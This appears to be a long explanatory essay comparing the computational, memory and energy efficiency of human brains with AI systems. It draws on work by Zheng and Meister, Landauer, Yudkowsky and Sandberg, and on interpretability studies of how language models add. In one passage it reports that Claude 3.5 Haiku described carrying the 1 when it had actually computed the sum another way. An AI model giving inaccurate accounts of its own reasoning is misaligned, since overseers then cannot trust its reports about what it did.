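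Even if a person's output is only 10 bits a second, producing it may take a lot of computation, because the size of an answer is a poor guide to the work needed to find it. A chess player in a typical position has around 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes produces about 0.03 bits a second, far less than a typist, even though choosing the move is no easier than typing. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to choose moves at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997.

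The 10 bits also exclude most of what the body does. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the figure captures only the slowest and most compressed part of the system, the part that chooses between goals. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube counts as a single choice, and positioning the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch add nothing to the count. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans that never reaches behaviour. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

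Small networks can do part of what a brain does, and Zheng and Meister's examples of them are better evidence that thinking needs little computation than their figure of 10 bits per second for human behaviour. One realistic model of a decision circuit has only 2,000 simulated neurons, yet it reproduces much of what experimenters see when macaques choose between options. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 units, about the number of neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has roughly 5,000 times as many.

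AlexNet also illustrates the objection about chess. It uses hundreds of thousands of units to choose one category out of 1,000, which yields 10 bits. The network is still a tiny fraction of the size of a brain, which suggests that many single abilities need little machinery. But a collection of such networks lacks the ability to switch between thousands of small tasks as circumstances change. Zheng and Meister cite a count of 45 such tasks in making a cup of tea, and suggest that routing information between tasks might occupy the billions of neurons behind our slow behaviour. They call this very speculative, and say that nobody has a convincing explanation for so many neurons. If the routing idea is right, an equally flexible machine might also need a great deal of routing, though it could omit any of that neural activity that turns out to be unnecessary.

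### How much a person learns in a lifetime

A similar argument concerns memory. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds about 10^9 bits, or one gigabit. That is 125 megabytes. (This is Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. The physicist behind the Landauer limit was Rolf.)

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer measured what people remember. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used multiple-choice questions, which could detect even a vague memory. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material separated memory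 from good guessing. Dividing the information retained by the time spent studying gave close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material, or somewhat more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime.

Zheng and Meister set a higher limit. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, and forgot nothing, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. They compare the total with the roughly 50 terabytes needed to record the strength of every synapse in a brain, which is about 10,000 times more.

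Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to address the possibility that the brain absorbs much more without our noticing. The kittens were raised among vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. Because they tilted their heads, they saw edges across about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Learning that change perfectly takes log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. The example works well for simple visual statistics but tells us less about skills. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle.

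Even if a gigabit is right, it measures only what people can show they remember. Landauer (1988) put this restriction in the title of his follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. A mind also has to find the right memory at the right moment. Programmers routinely use more storage to save operations, much as a book's index adds pages but saves the reader from going through all the others. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has so much more capacity than the facts require. If so, a machine that held a person's knowledge in a gigabit (125 megabytes) might need more operations to use it, not fewer.

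Merkle drew a bolder conclusion, that the hardware of 1988, or little more, might be enough for a device with human skills "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". His conclusion depends almost entirely on knowing how to organize the hardware, and the estimate of memory does not help with that.

### The 100-step rule

The brain is very slow at performing steps in sequence. In his imaginary dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. Some rare types, such as those bats use to echolocate, reach 1,000. People recognise a face or a word in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only about 100 sequential neural steps. Neuroscientists call this the 100-step rule. Merkle used much the same calculation to convert jumps into synaptic operations.

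The rule began as a challenge to AI programmers. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* notes that the best programs of its day needed millions of steps for tasks that people do in 100, and were less general. The brain can do this because a vast number of neurons can work during each step, so a small number of sequential steps can still involve a large number of operations.

Yudkowsky uses the rule to argue that a machine could get the same result with fewer operations. A processor that performs 1,000 operations in sequence each second can imitate 1,000 slow processors that each perform one, by doing their work in turn. The slow processors generally can't imitate the fast one. Suppose that each member of a team of 1,000 people opens one box a second, and another person opens 1,000 boxes a second. If the boxes are all in view, the team and the fast person can each open 1,000 in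 a second. If each box contains directions to the next, the fast person still needs one second, but the team needs 1,000 seconds because only one member can work at a time.

Both sides still open the same number of boxes, so this shows only that the fast worker saves time. A fast machine can save operations only on problems where slow processors do extra work to make up for their slowness. Choosing a chess move is one such problem. Suppose each position offers 30 moves and a program looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves. There are 30^4, or 810,000, final positions. A machine with no time for long sequences of steps would have to evaluate all of them at once. A machine that works through them in order can skip the remaining replies to a move once it finds a reply that refutes that move. If it tries the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 30^2 + 30^2 − 1 = 1,799 final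 positions, about 450 times fewer.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a spreadsheet on a computer that runs at 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion processing cores and an enormous number of stored results to make the spreadsheet usable, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently need that much computation.

Theoretical work supports the asymmetry. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and making decisions in sequence all include "inherently serial" problems, in which each step needs the result of the one before and extra processors don't help much. They define these problems using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Its results on which problems are inherently serial usually rest on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

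The asymmetry is a good reason to think that a fast serial machine needn't use more operations than a slow parallel one. Yudkowsky goes further and says that a sufficiently skilled builder could make general intelligence with fewer operations on the fast machine, and that a clear thinker should find this obvious. His claim is very plausible, but the size of the saving depends on how much of thinking resembles the chess search, where early results make later work unnecessary, and how much resembles recognising a face, where most of the operations can run in parallel, and nobody has measured this.

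### Clock speed and tokens

Current AI makes little use of the advantage Yudkowsky describes. Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems, designed for parallel work, face fundamental limits on serial problems. Language models run on chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once, but they produce tokens one at a time because each token depends on those before it.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works out what this does to their speed. Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, ticks 1.41 billion times a second. But fetching a number from even the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and starting up any calculation adds further delay. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices, and on this chip an efficient matrix multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds. A large model might have 100 layers with two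 such multiplications in each, one after another:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That allows 50 tokens a second. In the time the model takes to produce one token, the chip's clock ticks 28 million times.

By this count, a model goes through 200 large steps for each token, only twice as many as the 100-step rule allows a brain for recognising something. At 50 tokens a second, it performs 10,000 steps a second. A brain performs between 100 and 1,000, depending on whether each neural step takes 10 milliseconds or 1. The model therefore performs sequential steps 10 to 100 times faster than a brain. Comparing the chip's clock with a neuron firing 100 times a second would instead suggest a factor of 14 million.

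A computer's advantage over people also shrinks as the task becomes less like arithmetic. In the discussion below the post, one participant puts computers at least ten orders of magnitude ahead of people at multiplying 32-bit numbers. The same participant estimates that a language model writes perhaps 20 words a second, compared with one for a person typing quickly, though smaller models write faster at lower quality.

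These limits apply to a particular kind of chip. Another participant in the discussion proposed giving each of a model's 175 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) its own multiplier. The participant estimated that this machine could run about a million times faster than a brain but would need over 300,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The post's author replied that signals also need time to cross a machine. On a single chip with 10^15 multipliers, even light would cross too slowly for the clock to run much above 300,000 ticks a second.

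Faster chips would produce the same tokens sooner, but they wouldn't reduce the number of operations per token. To get the saving in the chess example, developers would still have to invent models that use early results to decide which later work to skip. Serial speed makes such designs practical.

### Exact arithmetic

Yudkowsky sees a similar asymmetry between precise and noisy operations. A computer can imitate a noisy component with a few extra operations, by adding a random number to an exact result, but getting an exact result from noisy components takes many more. If each reading of a quantity has a random error, averaging n independent readings reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of n. Reducing the error from one part in 10 to one part in 65,536, the precision of a 16-bit number, would take about 43 million readings.

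Splitting the number into binary digits, as computers do, avoids most of this extra work, and neurons could in principle do the same. Yudkowsky grants that some arrangement of neurons could add 16-bit numbers more efficiently than a person working out 16,986 + 11,398 in their head. But he expects such an arrangement to need more synapses than a computer needs transistors, because synapses are noisier. A simple 16-bit adding circuit has fewer than 500 transistors.

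Zheng and Meister doubt that neurons are as noisy as people assume. A single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of the pattern it responds to with 1-millisecond precision. In one experiment, a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex distinguished between two images as precisely as the monkey did. They also find little evidence that the brain keeps duplicate neurons to average out errors. If they're right, the brain does less work to counter noise than the argument implies, and a machine would save less work by being exact. Neurons would still be poor at 16-bit sums, since a spike carries about 2 bits.

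It is less clear how much exactness helps with thinking. Engineers often store the weights of trained networks as numbers of 8 bits or fewer, giving up some precision to save memory and energy. Exact hardware also doesn't guarantee exact thought. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant points out that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, was trained on a great deal of arithmetic but still couldn't do sums reliably. The chips it ran on added correctly billions of times a second, but the model couldn't use that ability directly, much as people can't use their neurons to sort a list. Later models do much better, and they can also pass a sum to a calculator program, which gives an exact answer with little computation.

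### Operations that brains can only approximate

Sandberg adds that computers can directly perform some useful operations that brains apparently can't. One is inverting a matrix, which can give the best weights for some networks in a single calculation. Each number in the inverse depends on the entire original matrix. A computer has that matrix in memory, but a synapse has access only to the signals that reach it.

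His more important example is backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights during training. After the network produces an answer, the training program measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The program could instead change one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the error fell, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs. Backpropagation calculates all million adjustments from one forward pass and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three runs.

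To do the same, a synapse would need information about the strengths of all the connections between itself and the output, and biologists know of no mechanism that would supply it. Sandberg therefore calls backpropagation biologically unrealistic. But he also says that researchers have described many approximations that are more realistic, and that brains "may well be doing it". If they are, the machine's advantage could be small, since a good approximation may be nearly as useful as the exact calculation.

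Sandberg's evidence that machines benefit is that a network can learn to recognise objects in a week, many months faster than a baby. As he acknowledges, object recognition is a small domain, and the baby is learning much else in the same months. Backpropagation needs little computation to work out each adjustment, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of examples a network needs. Children need fewer examples, so whatever brains use instead may learn more from each one. A method that uses little computation per adjustment can still use a lot in total if it has to make enormous numbers of adjustments.

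### Which design comes first

Yudkowsky says that it is possible "in principle" to build a general intelligence that computes much more efficiently than a brain, if the builders really know what they are doing. This is hard to dispute. Machines already sort and do arithmetic with fewer operations than a brain. For the brain to use the fewest possible operations for open-ended thought, evolution would have had to find that minimum while working with slow cells that communicate a couple of bits at a time, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Equal intelligence therefore probably does not require equal computation. But Yudkowsky adds that we know almost nothing about how much computing power AI takes at any particular level of knowledge, including the level developers have now.

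The first program to play world-class chess, Deep Blue, ran on a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were also strong in 1997, but according to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, they could match the best players only if given orders of magnitude more time. A phone can now run a program that beats any grandmaster, partly because chips have improved and partly because programmers have found better ways to search and to judge positions. Someone who said in 1990 that world-class chess didn't inherently require a supercomputer would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that the first machine to play at that level wouldn't be one. The first AI to match people at open-ended work could likewise use far more operations than a brain, even if a design that needs far fewer is possible.

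## Whether trained AI systems compute differently from people

Sandberg predicted in 2016 that AI built from scratch would use different processes, but he had few trained systems to check. There are now many, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedures inside them. They can read every number in a network, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. Neuroscientists can't do anything so precise in a living person, so for a few narrow tasks we know more about how a language model gets its answer than about how a person does.

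Nobody disputes that the hardware is different. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to reach the complexity of a single biological neuron. Brains also learn on many timescales, from seconds to years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has only two, a long and expensive training run and then a period of use in which its weights stay fixed. The report, based on an August 2025 workshop, concludes that language models "differ significantly from human brains in the implementation of their abilities". Implementation covers both hardware and procedure, so this conclusion doesn't establish how much the procedures differ.

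### Adding numbers by rotation

Some of the clearest evidence that trained AI systems compute differently from people comes from arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. The networks learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add by rotating. They stored the angles as sines and cosines, and deleting particular ones confirmed that the networks relied on them.

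In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found much the same circular method in three general-purpose language models doing ordinary addition, which is not a circular task. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. In these three models, the activations for a number behave like a position along a straight line combined with the hands of four dials. The dials complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. A line plus a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix. To add 36 and 59, the model in effect turns each dial by both amounts:

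| Dial | Turn per unit | 36 | 59 | Both together | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The total is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The straight line gives a rough size, which separates 95 from 195. The line and the 100-unit dial would be enough in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers on the 10-unit dial are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use dials for this kind of accuracy. They found GPT-J's straight-line representation too noisy for reliable addition.

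A network that stores angles as sines and cosines can't simply add the angles. It can use a trigonometric identity instead. For the 10-unit dial:

cos(216° + 324°) = cos 216° × cos 324° − sin 216° × sin 324° = −0.65 − 0.35 = −1

The angle with a cosine of −1 is 180 degrees, which is the position of 5 on that dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models do something like this. They couldn't isolate the calculation, but they could see where it happens in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Components mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

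To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and inserted its activations for a number from another sum. If those activations matter, the model's output should move towards the other sum's answer. Inserting an idealised helix, described by nine terms, had 86% of the effect of inserting the full activations. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix, but the account is incomplete. In three of five other tasks, including whole-number division, the helix captured less than a generic statistical summary of the activations did. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite rival work by Nikankin and colleagues, who think that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. They accept that rotation may be one of several methods.

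Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture in 2025 when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total. A parallel path computes the last digit, which must be 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

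Adding by rotation differs from the method people learn at school, but we don't know how far it differs from what their neurons do. Nobody has traced a sum through a person's neurons in comparable detail, so calling the network's method unlike ours means comparing the inside of a network with what people say about themselves. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that people also give fictitious accounts of their own thinking, and that human introspection is reliable mainly for slow, step-by-step calculations. Brains use periodic codes too, since grid cells, which help animals navigate, fire at regularly spaced locations.

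### Chess ideas from a machine

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so differences in method don't affect the result. In chess, a different method can produce moves that people wouldn't consider. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human chess players lack. They searched its activations for patterns that went with particular kinds of play, kept those that another network could learn from examples, and discarded those that human games already explained well. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating the remaining patterns. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at solving new positions of the same kind.

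The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only four players, but the experiment is good evidence that a system trained without human examples can find useful ideas that experts have missed. These ideas were still within reach of a human brain, since the grandmasters could learn them. Earlier work had also found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero, such as the value of pieces and the safety of the king. AlphaZero probably differs more from people in how it uses what it has learned, because it searches tens of thousands of positions a second, far more than a grandmaster can.

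### Predicting brain activity

The main evidence that language models resemble people comes from brain scans. In a typical study, volunteers listen to stories while a scanner measures blood flow in the brain, which rises where neurons are more active. Researchers feed the same stories to a language model and record its activations. They fit a formula that predicts each brain region's response from those activations, and test it on stories they left out of the fitting.

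*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a more structured version of this method. The researchers grouped a model's internal features into 270 clusters according to which tasks activated them. For example, one cluster responds to contradictions between two statements. They then used the activity of these clusters to predict brain responses. The average correlation across ten language-related regions was 0.407, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.367 for predictions from more standard language-model features, 0.219 for those from the older model BERT, and 0.123 for those from the rate of words alone.

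Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so 0.407 corresponds to about 17%. Some of the other 83% is noise in the scans, which no model could predict, so that figure doesn't measure how different the systems are. The pattern across regions is more informative. Predictions were best in areas that integrate meaning over a whole story and worse in areas that handle basic sensation, as one would expect if the model and the listener were both tracking the story's content.

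Two systems can track the same content using different procedures. A mercury thermometer and a digital one give closely correlated readings, although one relies on expanding liquid and the other on electrical resistance. Sun and colleagues say that their results do not imply biological equivalence. They also compared the functions of brain regions with those of matching model clusters. Agreement ranged from strong in one network of regions (a correlation of 0.774) to weak or absent in others. This comparison used written descriptions of what each region and cluster does, so it partly measures how similar the descriptions are.

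The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that comparing brains with artificial networks is like "the myopic leading the myopic", because researchers understand neither very well. The same article describes a 2024 preprint in which Ev Fedorenko and her colleagues found that the activity of different artificial networks can resemble both each other's and the brain's. She called this universality of representation.

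### Whether networks converge

AI could end up resembling people without copying them if very different systems tend to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both represented the same items as similar to each other. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, even though the language models had learned only from text and the vision networks only from images.

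The agreement was still low, with the best pairs scoring about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or a real difference. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found that clusters in two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model from Meta corresponded much more closely than chance would predict, but some matched clusters had different functions.

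Arithmetic is a more precise test because researchers can compare whole procedures in small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned modular addition on pictures. The generator uses the same kind of waves and trigonometric identities as the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, even though it is a different type of network and its input takes a different form.

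Other networks have converged less closely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same addition task. One-layer transformers used three to eight wave frequencies, while a more basic type of network used about half as many frequencies as there were possible input numbers. The paper proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits. Whether they count as one procedure or several therefore depends on how abstractly they are described.

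How different a network's procedure looks can depend on the mathematics used to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained on modular multiplication convert each number to an exponent and add the exponents. Analysts had thought this procedure was fundamentally different from the simple one for addition, because it seemed to use waves of every frequency. The paper attributes that appearance to the choice of mathematical tool, since the pattern becomes simple with a tool suited to multiplication. For example, with 7 as the modulus, 3^2 leaves a remainder of 2 and 3^4 leaves a remainder of 4, so the network can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 6. The answer is 1, because 3^6 leaves a remainder of 1, as does 8 when divided by 7. Engineers multiplied in much the same way for centuries with slide rules and tables of logarithms.

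### A workspace inside a language model

The comparisons so far have covered single calculations and what a network represents. A July 2026 study of Claude models examined how a model organises several steps of reasoning and found a closer resemblance to people.

Global workspace theory is an influential account of conscious thought. It holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes that run in parallel without our noticing, while a small selection of information enters a workspace shared by all the processes. According to the theory, we can report what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something that plays the same role in Claude. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model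 more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They call this set of patterns the J-space. About 25 of the patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

Changing this small part can change the model's conclusions. Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

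Routine work depends little on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active patterns at each point in the text barely affected Claude's performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a review was positive. In its strongest form, however, the suppression reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step from near perfect to near zero.

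The J-space also showed the order in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 became prominent first, then 42, then the answer 49, each in later layers than the last. A person would probably take the same steps in the same order. But the model may do individual additions outside the J-space, by a less familiar method. Swapping the J-space patterns that represent small numbers often failed to change Claude's answers, and one explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that the model handles small whole numbers elsewhere. A language model could therefore plan a calculation much as a person does but carry out each step quite differently.

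Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. Training produced the workspace without anyone designing it, and they suggest that it may be a general solution to flexible thinking that brains and machines both arrive at. They also list large differences. The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas information moves through Claude's layers in one direction for each token. Claude has no separate population of workspace units, conversations don't change its weights, and it can look back at all the earlier text equally easily. Its workspace also seems to hold about six coherent ideas at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory.

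One reason to discount the resemblance somewhat is that Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns tied to words, so a workspace made of words is partly what their method was bound to find. They acknowledge that it misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token. If Claude also reasons without words, the method would miss that too. The findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Outside replication is still limited, though *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

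### Why some likeness is unsurprising

Language models learn by predicting billions of pages of text that people wrote. To predict the next word well, a model must make the distinctions people make in writing, such as between spiders and ants or between Spanish and French. We should therefore expect models to group things somewhat as people do, and the resemblance is only weak evidence that all intelligent systems would think this way.

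Text constrains the procedure much less. It contains sums, their answers and sometimes the written working, but no record of what happened in the writer's neurons, so a model can use any procedure that predicts the next word. Fellous and colleagues also point out that language expresses thought but isn't the same as thought. A model can therefore learn from textbooks how people explain addition and, separately, learn a way of adding that no textbook describes. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had done something else.

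Written reasoning also brings models closer to people. Developers found that models solve harder problems if they first write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought. These steps resemble a person's working because models learned from working that people wrote. Gurnee and colleagues found that writing out steps also partly replaces the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly.

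### Reasoning without words

Words may be an inefficient way for a machine to reason. Many tokens in a written solution serve only to form sentences, and the model runs all its layers for each one. Having a model reason without words is therefore a fairly direct test of Sandberg's idea of a compressed process.

In 2024, researchers at Meta tested a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A language model normally converts its final activations into a single token and feeds that token back in as input. Coconut feeds the activations back directly, so the model doesn't have to produce a word at each step. The activations can then represent several possible next reasoning steps at once.

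The results on the small model GPT-2 depended on the task. On ProsQA, logic problems that require searching through a web of relationships, Coconut got 97.0% right with about 14 tokens per problem, while written reasoning got 77.5% right with about 49. Both were nearly perfect on an easier set called ProntoQA, but Coconut used 9 tokens and written reasoning used 93. On school mathematics problems, Coconut got only 34.1% right with 8 tokens, compared with 42.9% with 25 tokens for written reasoning. A 2025 method called CODI matched the accuracy of written reasoning on the mathematics problems in a model of the same size, with reasoning about a third as long.

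A model can also reason in words but use fewer of them. With Chain of Draft, another method from 2025, the model writes only a few words for each step. On the same kind of mathematics problems, this cut the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-4o used by 79%, from 205 to 44, but its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%, which means it made nearly twice as many mistakes.

These methods save a factor of three to ten, which is useful but far smaller than the gap of many orders of magnitude between a brain and a sorting program. The wordless methods worked most clearly on small models and well-defined puzzles. We don't know whether larger models trained from the start to reason without words would find much shorter procedures. Reasoning that way may be harder to learn, because models can imitate many worked examples of written reasoning but have no comparable supply of wordless examples.

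### Different procedures and the number of operations

"Fundamentally different" is accurate for the hardware but too strong for the representations inside language models. Claude orders the steps of a long calculation much as a person would, but the way language models add two numbers isn't the method people learn at school, and it probably isn't what their neurons do either. Sandberg was therefore right to expect different processes, at least at the level of individual steps. Researchers have decoded only a few narrow abilities, so the same may not hold for judgement or scientific research.

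Addition also suggests that a method different from people's is not necessarily a compact one. GPT-J has about 6 billion weights and performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 12 billion operations, yet it gets one in five two-digit sums wrong. The simple adding circuit described earlier makes no such mistakes. GPT-J's rotating dials are a neat method, but training put them inside a general-purpose network that has to run in full for every token, whether that token completes a sum or a sentence.

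## What AI systems cost to run next to people

A language model wastes a lot of computation when it runs its whole network to add two small numbers. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested at a summit in India in February 2026 that it may still use less energy than a person to answer most questions. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an interviewer had asked him about the electricity AI needs. Altman replied that a fair comparison counts only the energy the AI and the person each use to answer a question, not the energy spent on training the AI or raising the person. By that measure, he said, AI had "probably" caught up already.

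In a June 2025 blog post, before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how he got the number. That is about 1,200 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute. If the figure is right, ChatGPT used less energy on an average query than a brain uses on a question that takes a person more than a minute.

### Energy per word

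Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, made the comparison word by word. (MACs are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic of neural networks.) People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, so the energy per word is:

20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, which works out to 4 to 12 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, counting two tokens as one word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

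Some models use more energy than those 12. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models whose weights anyone can download. One large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, used roughly 3 joules per token. At two tokens a word, that is about 6 joules per word, the same as the human figure. Energy per word is also an imperfect comparison, because a model may write 300 words where a person would say 20.

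People can reasonably disagree about how much of a person's energy use to count. The brain spends much of its 20 watts on seeing, hearing and keeping the body going, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it because nobody can switch those processes off. One could also count the rest of the body, since it keeps the brain alive. The whole body uses about 100 watts, so a spoken word would then take 30 joules.

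There is also a case for counting almost none of the brain's energy use in the comparison. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, point out that a brain uses about the same amount of energy whatever it is doing. Answering a question therefore adds little to that amount, and someone who asks ChatGPT instead of thinking doesn't save 20 watts. So AI can use less energy per answer than a person and still add to the world's total energy use.

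### Many users on one machine

The low energy per word depends on the machine serving many users at once, a condition that doesn't apply to people. To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes the same time and energy whether one person is waiting for a token or a hundred. Companies therefore batch requests, processing many users' requests together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

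Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

energy per token = (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy used separately for each request, and k is the energy used to load the weights. As b grows, each request's share of the loading energy, k ÷ b, shrinks towards zero.

As a rough example, suppose a model has 50 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 50 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of main memory. The chip can read that memory at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights takes about 15 milliseconds. If the chip draws 500 watts while doing this, k is 7.5 joules. The arithmetic for one token is about 10^11 FLOP, which takes 0.07 joules at the chip's peak efficiency, or roughly a hundredth of k.

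| Users in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

With one user, this model needs more than twice as much energy per word as a person. With three or more, it needs less.

Batching saves less in practice than the table shows, partly because each conversation needs its own memory. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models that generate text, images or video, and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. A robot working alone in a field can't fill its batches the way a company with millions of customers usually can.

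Olin-Ammentorp's other condition is that the model's memory is tiny compared with the brain's. He multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 4.7 bits each, an estimate based on how much synapses vary in size, and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. That is about 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes held by the largest of the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed. A model that needed even 59 terabytes would have to spread over more than 200 such systems, and would need a very large number of users to bring its energy per word down to a person's.

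We don't know whether a machine as capable as a person would need that much memory. The 59 to 590 terabytes measure the brain's capacity, while Thomas Landauer estimated that people can show they remember only 125 megabytes. The brain does have a clear advantage in serving a single user efficiently, because its synapses both store their own strengths and do the computing, so it doesn't have to move stored data to a processor.

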